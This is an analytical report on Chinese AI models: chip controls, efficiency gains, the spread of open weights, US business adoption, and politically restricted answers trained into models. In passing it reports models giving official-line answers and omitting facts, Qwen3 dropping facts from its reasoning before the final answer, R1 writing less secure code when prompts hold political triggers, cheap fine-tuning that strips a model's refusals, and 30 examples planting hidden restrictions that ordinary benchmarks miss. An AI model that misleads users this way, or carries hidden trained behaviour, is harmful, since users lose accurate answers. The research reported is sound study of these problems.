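*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. That is three times the lag Raschka measured in early December, but well short of the 14-month gap of May 2024.

Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model came as close to the leaders as the one before. Suppose a laboratory's model is three months behind at release. If the next one comes six months later, the lag grows to nine months by then and averages six. If the next one takes 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because several laboratories release models at different times.

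Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, also expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips. In the interview that EconoTimes summarises, Sun expected companies that work only on AI models, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, to face the most pressure, and thought DeepSeek was better placed because of its efficient designs and experience with Huawei's chips.

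### Getting more from the same chips

Chinese laboratories kept improving their models' efficiency during these delays. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai can offer much of what it wanted from a larger model without pre-training one from scratch. But this is Z.ai's own comparison, and the company still plans to finish the 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, so it evidently still thinks size matters.

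DeepSeek has published much more about its own answer, the model V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design for agents, which read long documents and records of their earlier steps but write comparatively little. The model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most of the input passes through only half of the network's layers.

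The design saves even more memory. V4 compressed the keys and values it stored for earlier text by merging those of several tokens into one entry. V4.1-Flash also shares these entries among several layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. It needs 890 bytes of fast memory for each token of earlier text, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 3.6, so a chip with 50 gigabytes to spare could hold 56 such conversations at once instead of 14. This matters a great deal in China, where fast memory is one of the main limits on the supply of AI chips.

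V4.1-Flash also made good use of its training. DeepSeek reports that its base model is about as good as V4-Pro's at reasoning, programming and general knowledge, with a third of the parameters and a quarter as many in use for each token. It pre-trained the model on 45 trillion tokens. By the same calculation as for V3, that took

6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

only about 30% more than V3. In less than two years, DeepSeek had produced a far better base model with only slightly more compute.

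These gains support the Brookings argument that a laboratory can achieve a lot with few chips, but do not show that scarcity caused the gains. DeepSeek attributes the design to the cost and memory needed to serve agents, which are also problems for American companies. DeepSeek admits that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, and trails the largest closed models at working with images. It plans to build larger models on the same design.

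Efficiency gains help most with serving users. Cutting memory use to a quarter can help an overloaded service almost as much as a large delivery of chips. Such savings do less to speed up the next model, because a laboratory has to run many experiments to find them.

### Chinese chips as a replacement

Lau predicted that the American controls would "speed up" China's chip industry, because every Chinese company would have to rely on it. Experts who spoke to the news agency AFP expected the controls to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing a stronger incentive to develop its own (AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)).

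Alibaba provides the best evidence for this view. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that the company is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Wu said these chips could already support training very large models and that Chinese computing power was "developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026)). If the new Qwen is good, it will weaken the claim that Chinese laboratories need Nvidia's chips for pre-training. But Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has a reason to praise the chips, and nobody outside the company has seen the model.

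Chip supply is a bigger problem than chip design. T-Head will not mass-produce two newer chips until 2027, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Wu said that extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 would give Alibaba more control over how quickly it improves its models, which implies that a lack of chips limits the company now.

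Chinese chips have been catching up in memory speed, which matters most for inference. Their memory speed rose by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% for other countries' chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's B200 still had almost twice the memory speed of Huawei's 910C, and at those growth rates China would need more than seven years to close the gap. However, improvements come in jumps, and Epoch AI thought the next generation of Chinese chips might catch up if manufacturers could get enough fast memory despite the controls on it.

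If production grows as Alibaba expects, the November rule would slow Chinese companies for a year or two and then matter less. Whether that would count as a success depends on whether the policy is meant to delay China or to stop it.

### Signs of a lasting slowdown

Most of the evidence from November consists of expectations, and companies will show over the next year whether they were right.

- **Release dates.** Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so K4 would normally follow in January 2027. A release in July or later would bear out the forecast. Tencent released its latest Hunyuan model in mid-November, so at its 2026 pace the next would arrive in mid-January. One late model could have many causes, but repeated delays at several companies would be hard to explain without the shortage.
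- **The gap at each release.** If new Chinese models are six or nine months behind on the day they come out, instead of two or three, their developers are falling behind and not just releasing less often.
- **Service to users.** Cloud growth below 45% at Alibaba, or new limits on popular models, would suggest that Chinese chips and more efficient designs cannot meet demand.
- **Models trained on Chinese chips.** A Qwen model close to the American leaders would be strong evidence against a lasting slowdown. If Alibaba publishes the weights, DePue's method could check whether training began on Nvidia's chips.
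- **Chip prices.** Controlled chips have become more expensive inside China, as EconoTimes reports. Outside China, the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, according to The Business Times, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If both trends continue, the rule is probably keeping computing power from Chinese companies.

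Comparing companies could also help separate the effects of the chip shortage from those of the safeguards against distillation. Tencent blames its delay on chips, and Anthropic did not name Tencent among the companies that had copied Claude. Z.ai's delay began before the rule took effect, and one of Reuters' sources blamed that delay partly on the safeguards. If Tencent soon returns to its old pace while Z.ai does not, access to American models may matter more than access to American chips.

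## Why open models spread beyond the reach of chip controls

Chip controls can delay the next Chinese model but cannot withdraw one that people have already downloaded. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing, Kimi K4 may come out many months late. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, are already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

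### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, retrain them and publish the result, as DeepSeek did when it turned Alibaba's and Meta's models into small reasoning models. American controls on China's access to computing power do not affect a German bank that runs a Chinese model on its own chips.

The bank does need enough memory to hold the weights:

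M = N × b / 8,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits that store each one, and M is the memory in bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the memory for three models and, in brackets, the number of H100s that would hold the weights.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen model distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 64 GB (1) | 32 GB (1) | 16 GB (1) |
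| R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB (17) | 671 GB (9) | 336 GB (5) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB (60) | 2,400 GB (30) | 1,200 GB (15) |

The chips must hold all of R1's parameters because each token may need different experts. They also need room for the keys and values of earlier text, so these chip counts are minimums. Storing each parameter in fewer bits can make the answers slightly worse, but at 4 bits the distilled model fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nine H100s for R1 would cost about $270,000 to buy at $30,000 each, or $18 an hour to rent at $2 each. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the cost of hardware for the largest models at up to millions of dollars, which is consistent with $1.8 million for 60 H100s.

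Serving many people takes far more chips than running one copy of a model. Suppose 16 chips hold one copy and can answer 500 people at once. A service for 500,000 simultaneous users would then need 16,000 chips. Publishing the weights makes the model free to copy but doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to serve those users.

### How widely Chinese models have spread

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models from Hugging Face. They assigned each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters, and counted total downloads since November 2023:

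| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share in March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. The Chinese share of new derived models, which other developers make by retraining a published model, rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand identified each derived model's parent from the label on its Hugging Face page and excluded derived models with five downloads or fewer.

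Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while automated testing software may download the same small model thousands of times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. About three-quarters of all the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so most of this spread involves models that run on a single chip.

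Other counts give China a smaller share. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data that put it at 41% of downloads over the past year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that China had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and the United States had 15.8%. It counted at most one download per user per day and included image and speech models. More than half of the downloads it counted were of models released by individuals and online communities, many of whom repackage larger developers' models. All three counts put China ahead of the United States.

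These figures don't show how much of the use is outside China, but scientific papers give some indication. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles with software that distinguished models the researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, an estimated 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used Chinese open models, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Researchers with no visible link to China used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones.

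*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. The two results may be compatible, because researchers often test a model without relying on it. In Dunivin's data, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families. Jin and colleagues also found almost no mention of Chinese models in American patents, although researchers at American companies work with these models. They suspect companies omit the names for legal and political reasons, so public documents probably understate commercial use.

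### The House report on American companies

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on Chinese models in American business. Their committees had investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from three companies (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

The short-term rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its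 Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in performance. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing. There was also little American competition, and in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

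The chairmen compare this with the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to the new report, removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

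DoorDash's evidence supports this comparison only in part. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model also doesn't require physical work on masts, as replacing radios does. The chairmen have a stronger argument that models are harder to trace than radios, because a developer can retrain and rename a model without disclosing its origin, as happened with Composer 2.

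Misuse is another concern. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Neither Z.ai nor the US government can repair the altered copies.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones are:

- an American programme to develop open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product;
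- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models.

The chairmen also want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Forbes put that trade at about $500 million a year. Most of these proposals concern American purchases and sales that chip controls do not cover.

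### Whether adoption gives China influence

The chairmen think Beijing wants foreign users to depend on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Mark Montgomery of FDD told Smalley that China is using state policy and capital to kill off competition. Michael Horowitz similarly argues that adoption matters more than the frontier gap. Webster suggests China may benefit in milder ways if people who build on its models think better of the country and Qwen's users buy more from Chinese cloud companies. The models also carry political restrictions from their training, which may remain when they are used abroad.

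Developers have little direct power over the models people download, though. A downloaded copy keeps working if the developer later changes the terms, and the committees accept that running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. China's influence therefore depends mainly on whether users want the next version, which a chip shortage could delay or make less attractive.

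Those who put more weight on chips can point out that every large service still needs hardware. Outside China that hardware is often American, so a foreign company that adopts Qwen may still be a customer of Nvidia. They can also argue that a cheap model from last year is no substitute for the best one, though this depends on the work. Airbnb's models answer customers and summarise calls, which a good older model can do well. The choice of model matters more for difficult scientific tasks. In tests by Amazon (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 67.9% of one set and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 35.7%.

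The controls may also have encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish their models' weights. Webster mentions the shortage of chips for serving users as one reason. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model for users on their own chips, and the laboratory still gains attention, investors and recruits.

To look for a wider effect, Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Forks are copies of a project that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. This fits the idea that restrictions made open models more valuable in China. But Chinese policy had favoured open source since at least 2015, and a popular new model can cause a burst of copying, so the figures do not show that the controls caused the rise.

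### American and European open models

Eleven days after the House report, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data, much the same reasons that the committees had heard. Mistral, a French company, had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon published these scores, in per cent:

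| Test of agents | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE (software) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 57.8 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 3.1 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Kimi beats Ergo on all three public tests and loses only on Amazon's own test. Amazon kept that test's data out of Ergo's training, but the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, which it knows better than Moonshot does. Large 4 trails Ergo by at least 12 points on every test, but it gives companies an option from neither China nor the United States.

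Good American models can win users quickly. After 180 days, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for its size, which is roughly the number the tenth most popular model had at the same age. DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached the benchmark for its class. Ergo may spread more slowly. At 8 bits, its weights alone would fill 14 H100s. Amazon also designed it to run best on Amazon's own chips, so TechCrunch thought it unclear how easily others could run it, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Neither Ergo nor Large 4 competes with the small Qwen models that make up most Chinese downloads.

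### Whether Chinese laboratories will stay open

Some Chinese laboratories have become more careful about what they publish. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to the House report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Goldman Sachs expects that laboratories could also start charging cloud companies to host their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Such terms could bring in revenue, but they would weaken the price advantage that attracted companies like Airbnb.

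The Chinese government may go further and limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future releases. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, with simple registration for basic open tools and a ban on publishing the most sensitive models.

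Large releases have continued since those talks. In August Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for more open source, but also for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control, and thinks that growing hacking ability could push it towards restriction.

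## Political content restrictions built into Chinese open models

A company that downloads a Chinese model also gets any answers or refusals about Chinese politics that its developer trained into it. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, DeepSeek's R1 answered that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come. It gives such answers even when it runs on a computer with no connection to DeepSeek.

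### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules for chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. A company that discovers illegal content must stop its model from producing it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and tell the authorities. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

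The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, and they do not mention published weights. A German bank that runs a Chinese model for its own staff therefore has no duties under them. But the model's developer usually also serves users in China, so the bank gets a model trained with Chinese rules in mind.

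A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, gives the details. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, contains three requirements that bear on political content:

- Developers must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
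- At least 90% of a sample of the model's output must be free of 31 kinds of risk. A draft of the companion standard on training data, also translated by CSET, begins its list of risks with violations of socialist core values.
- The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and must answer all others.

The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it, so a developer cannot comply just by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. The last requirement also discourages blanket refusals, so a developer may find it safer to train the model to give an approved answer.

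R1 came out before this standard, but a technical document from February 2024 already called for companies to assess their own services and submit the results when they registered. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the later standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

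The authorities enforce the political rules. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. In a 2025 campaign, regulators reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites that campaign as evidence that regulators make companies change their models.

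### Filters and trained restrictions

A company can restrict political content with a filter, a separate program on its servers that checks questions and answers. Pan and Xu found, for example, that some questions to Baidu's Ernie Bot triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and then the whole conversation disappeared. The developer's filter doesn't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere.

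Developers can also train a restriction into a model's weights, and every copy of the weights then includes it. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues say they believe R1 was the first model to show such restrictions when run privately. Earlier reports concerned chatbots on Chinese companies' websites, where an outsider cannot easily tell a trained restriction from a filter.

### How much R1 restricts

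Naseh and colleagues identified 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filtering matters because American models also refuse many questions about China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high restricted about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an older collection about the Chinese Communist Party, and many of those prompts asked for something harmful.

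From the remaining questions, the researchers kept the 10,030 that R1 restricted. They then put the same questions to R1 in other languages and to related models:

| Model and language | Restricted answers |
|---|---:|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six small models distilled from R1, English | 0.15–0.30% |
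| R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained R1, English | 0% |

The first figure doesn't measure how often R1 restricts political questions in general. In a more informative second test, another model wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, and R1 restricted all 30 on 66 of the topics. The least restricted topic was the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign of 1958, and R1 still restricted two-thirds of the questions about it.

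R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, so the large difference between them probably comes from post-training. But the table exaggerates the difference because the researchers selected questions that R1 restricted and did not do the same for V3.

### Chinese and foreign models compared

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

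BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu tested explanations for the refusals other than government rules. If the Chinese text used in training caused the refusals, asking in English should have removed most of them. English did reduce refusals, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the cause was that Chinese models were less capable, or that their developers were more cautious in general, the models should also have refused harmless questions. On the 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups' refusal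 rates were much closer.

ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 Measures, refused least. The timing may be why, but the model's origins in a university may explain it just as well, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals. They also questioned the models through programming interfaces, where filters could have affected some answers. Their results are therefore good evidence of what users of Chinese services encounter, while the tests of R1 show more directly what restrictions a downloaded model contains.

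### The US government's scores

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also measures how often a model repeats inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. Its first test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The score for a set of n questions is

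S = (100/n) × Σ (a_q / k_q),

where k_q is the number of official narratives that CAISI listed for question q, and a_q is the number with which the model's answer agrees. If CAISI lists four narratives for a question and the answer repeats one, that question scores 25%. A score of 25% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the answers are propaganda.

CAISI tested how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in September 2025, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2% to 3%. Across the three DeepSeek models it tested, CAISI found four times as many of these narratives as in the American models.

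CAISI's latest published scores, from December 2025, are based on a larger set of questions, so they are not comparable with the September figures. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. That assessment fits research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, reported in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), which suggested that DeepSeek's restrictions had tightened in the months after R1.

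These scores look low beside the results for R1 because the tests measure different things. Naseh and colleagues looked for the topics R1 restricts most and counted any evasive answer. CAISI counts only agreement with narratives on its list, so a model that refuses to answer may still get a low score.

CAISI has published no such score for the Chinese models of 2026. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and its July *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) cover other subjects, such as capability. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda and censorship. He pointed out that the Trump administration had directed CAISI to study this in its AI plan. The scores for R1 and Kimi K2 may therefore not apply to V4 or Kimi K3.

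### From refusal to the official line

In tests of R1, 97.3% of its restricted English answers were stock statements favourable to China. Only 2.7% were refusals, which are the easiest restriction to notice. R1 skipped its usual reasoning in both cases, so its restrictions are fairly easy to recognise, at least for a user who can see whether the model reasoned.

Omission is harder to detect. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese expert on nuclear weapons. A false answer like this could also come from gaps in the training data, since Chinese censorship removes such facts from the text available.

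Some answers include an official position that the user did not ask for. In an Estonian test, DeepSeek responded vaguely to a question about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, from the newsletter underreportedchina, describes this case and others in which models steered users towards organisations or views that Beijing favours.

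A reasoning model can also include facts in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer. CEIAS found that Alibaba's Qwen3 sometimes set out rules in its reasoning for handling questions about China, then dropped or reworded the facts in its final answer. A user who sees only the answer has no sign that the reasoning contained more.

### Whether derived models inherit the restrictions

The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 inherited almost none of its political restrictions. They restricted at most 0.30% of the questions, mostly ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre, probably because very few of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek trained them on were restricted answers.

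Naseh and colleagues tested how many of R1's answers about Taiwan it would take to pass its restrictions on to another model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of these answers. With 30 added, the model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores hardly changed, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the restriction. The model also began to restrict its answers on other Chinese political topics and more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

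In a newer experiment, a distilled model also inherited little of its teacher's political restrictions. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, distilled a model for financial work from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model said evidence showed the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of questions, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The company tested only one teacher and one student, and could not explain why the restrictions did not carry over.

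Developers who start from a Chinese model's weights have had more trouble. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that they struggled to remove the official line. The two findings are compatible. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collects, so answers about finance teach it little about Tiananmen. A model built directly on Chinese weights keeps whatever later training does not change. Cursor's Composer 2 is in this second group because it is built on a Moonshot base model, but that does not show that it restricts political content.

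### Perplexity's R1 1776

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 because it did not want to offer users the original. It identified about 300 restricted topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The resulting model, R1 1776, did not restrict its answers to any of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues asked it.

Perplexity reports that its model R1 1776 kept R1's ability in mathematics and reasoning. This is the company's own finding, but it is plausible because Perplexity used only 40,000 prompts, compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for R1.

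The retraining, though, may have made answers about China less accurate. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer most of the restricted questions in full, then had two OpenAI models judge which version's answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The percentages reflect the judgments of other AI models and don't measure how many facts each version got right. The results suggest that R1 contained a good deal of information that its answers normally left out, and that removing a restriction does not guarantee a true answer.

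### Political terms and insecure code

Restrictions might also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in the background information, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests.

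CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, while Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to the copy of the report in SMEStreet's *CrowdStrike Research*. R1 refused to write any code in 45% of cases that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, according to heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms*.

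The Tibet result is based on few cases. Fifty tasks run five times each give 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the normal rate would produce. With 121 variations to compare, chance could account for part of a difference that size. Other additions to the prompt also changed code quality, although CrowdStrike found the effect especially strong for politically sensitive ones.

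CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its other work. This is a hypothesis, since CrowdStrike could not examine how DeepSeek trained the model. The finding also concerns R1, so it is weak evidence about the code that V4 writes.

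### Replies to the concern

Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and American models also absorb Chinese propaganda. Fortune (2026) describes research that found Chinese state media in training data, and reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it evaluated. Lawfare compares DeepSeek with xAI's Grok, as models that follow their makers' positions.

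This reply corrects the idea that only Chinese models are biased, but Pan and Xu's results show a large difference in degree. The source of the restrictions also matters. American companies choose their own policies, so a user who distrusts one model can consult another, but switching from DeepSeek to Kimi may not help because Chinese companies must all follow the same political rules.

Defenders of open models also point out that anyone can examine and retrain them, as Perplexity did. But a company must know that its product contains a Chinese model and decide that retraining is worth the effort. Perplexity had a strong reason to retrain because it answers the public's questions on every subject, while a company that uses a model only to summarise customers' complaints has much less reason to do so.

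The restrictions hardly matter to many businesses because their work never touches Chinese politics, but it is not always obvious which questions will be affected. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. Financial companies told CTGT's founder that they worried about how a model would describe risk in China's property market. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives another example, a question about what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. A company can test for such problems in its own field before adopting a model.

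### What the restrictions mean for chip controls

Some American critics of China combine concerns about chips and political restrictions in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that DeepSeek's model covertly censors information and that the company appears to have built it with restricted chips. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) cites Chinese models' alignment with the Communist Party as one reason to "go on offense against China's AI developers".

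Chip controls can do very little about the restrictions. Thirty examples were enough to teach a small model to restrict its answers to questions about Taiwan, so even a laboratory with very few chips can do such training. The controls could reduce the influence of Chinese narratives abroad if they made future Chinese models late or unattractive. But if the controls led more Chinese laboratories to publish their models' weights, they would spread the restrictions further.

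The restrictions are more relevant to Amodei's fear of what an authoritarian government might do with powerful AI. They show that Beijing can make private laboratories change how their models behave, which is some evidence of state control over the developers. However, making a chatbot avoid discussing Tiananmen is very different from directing a laboratory's military work.

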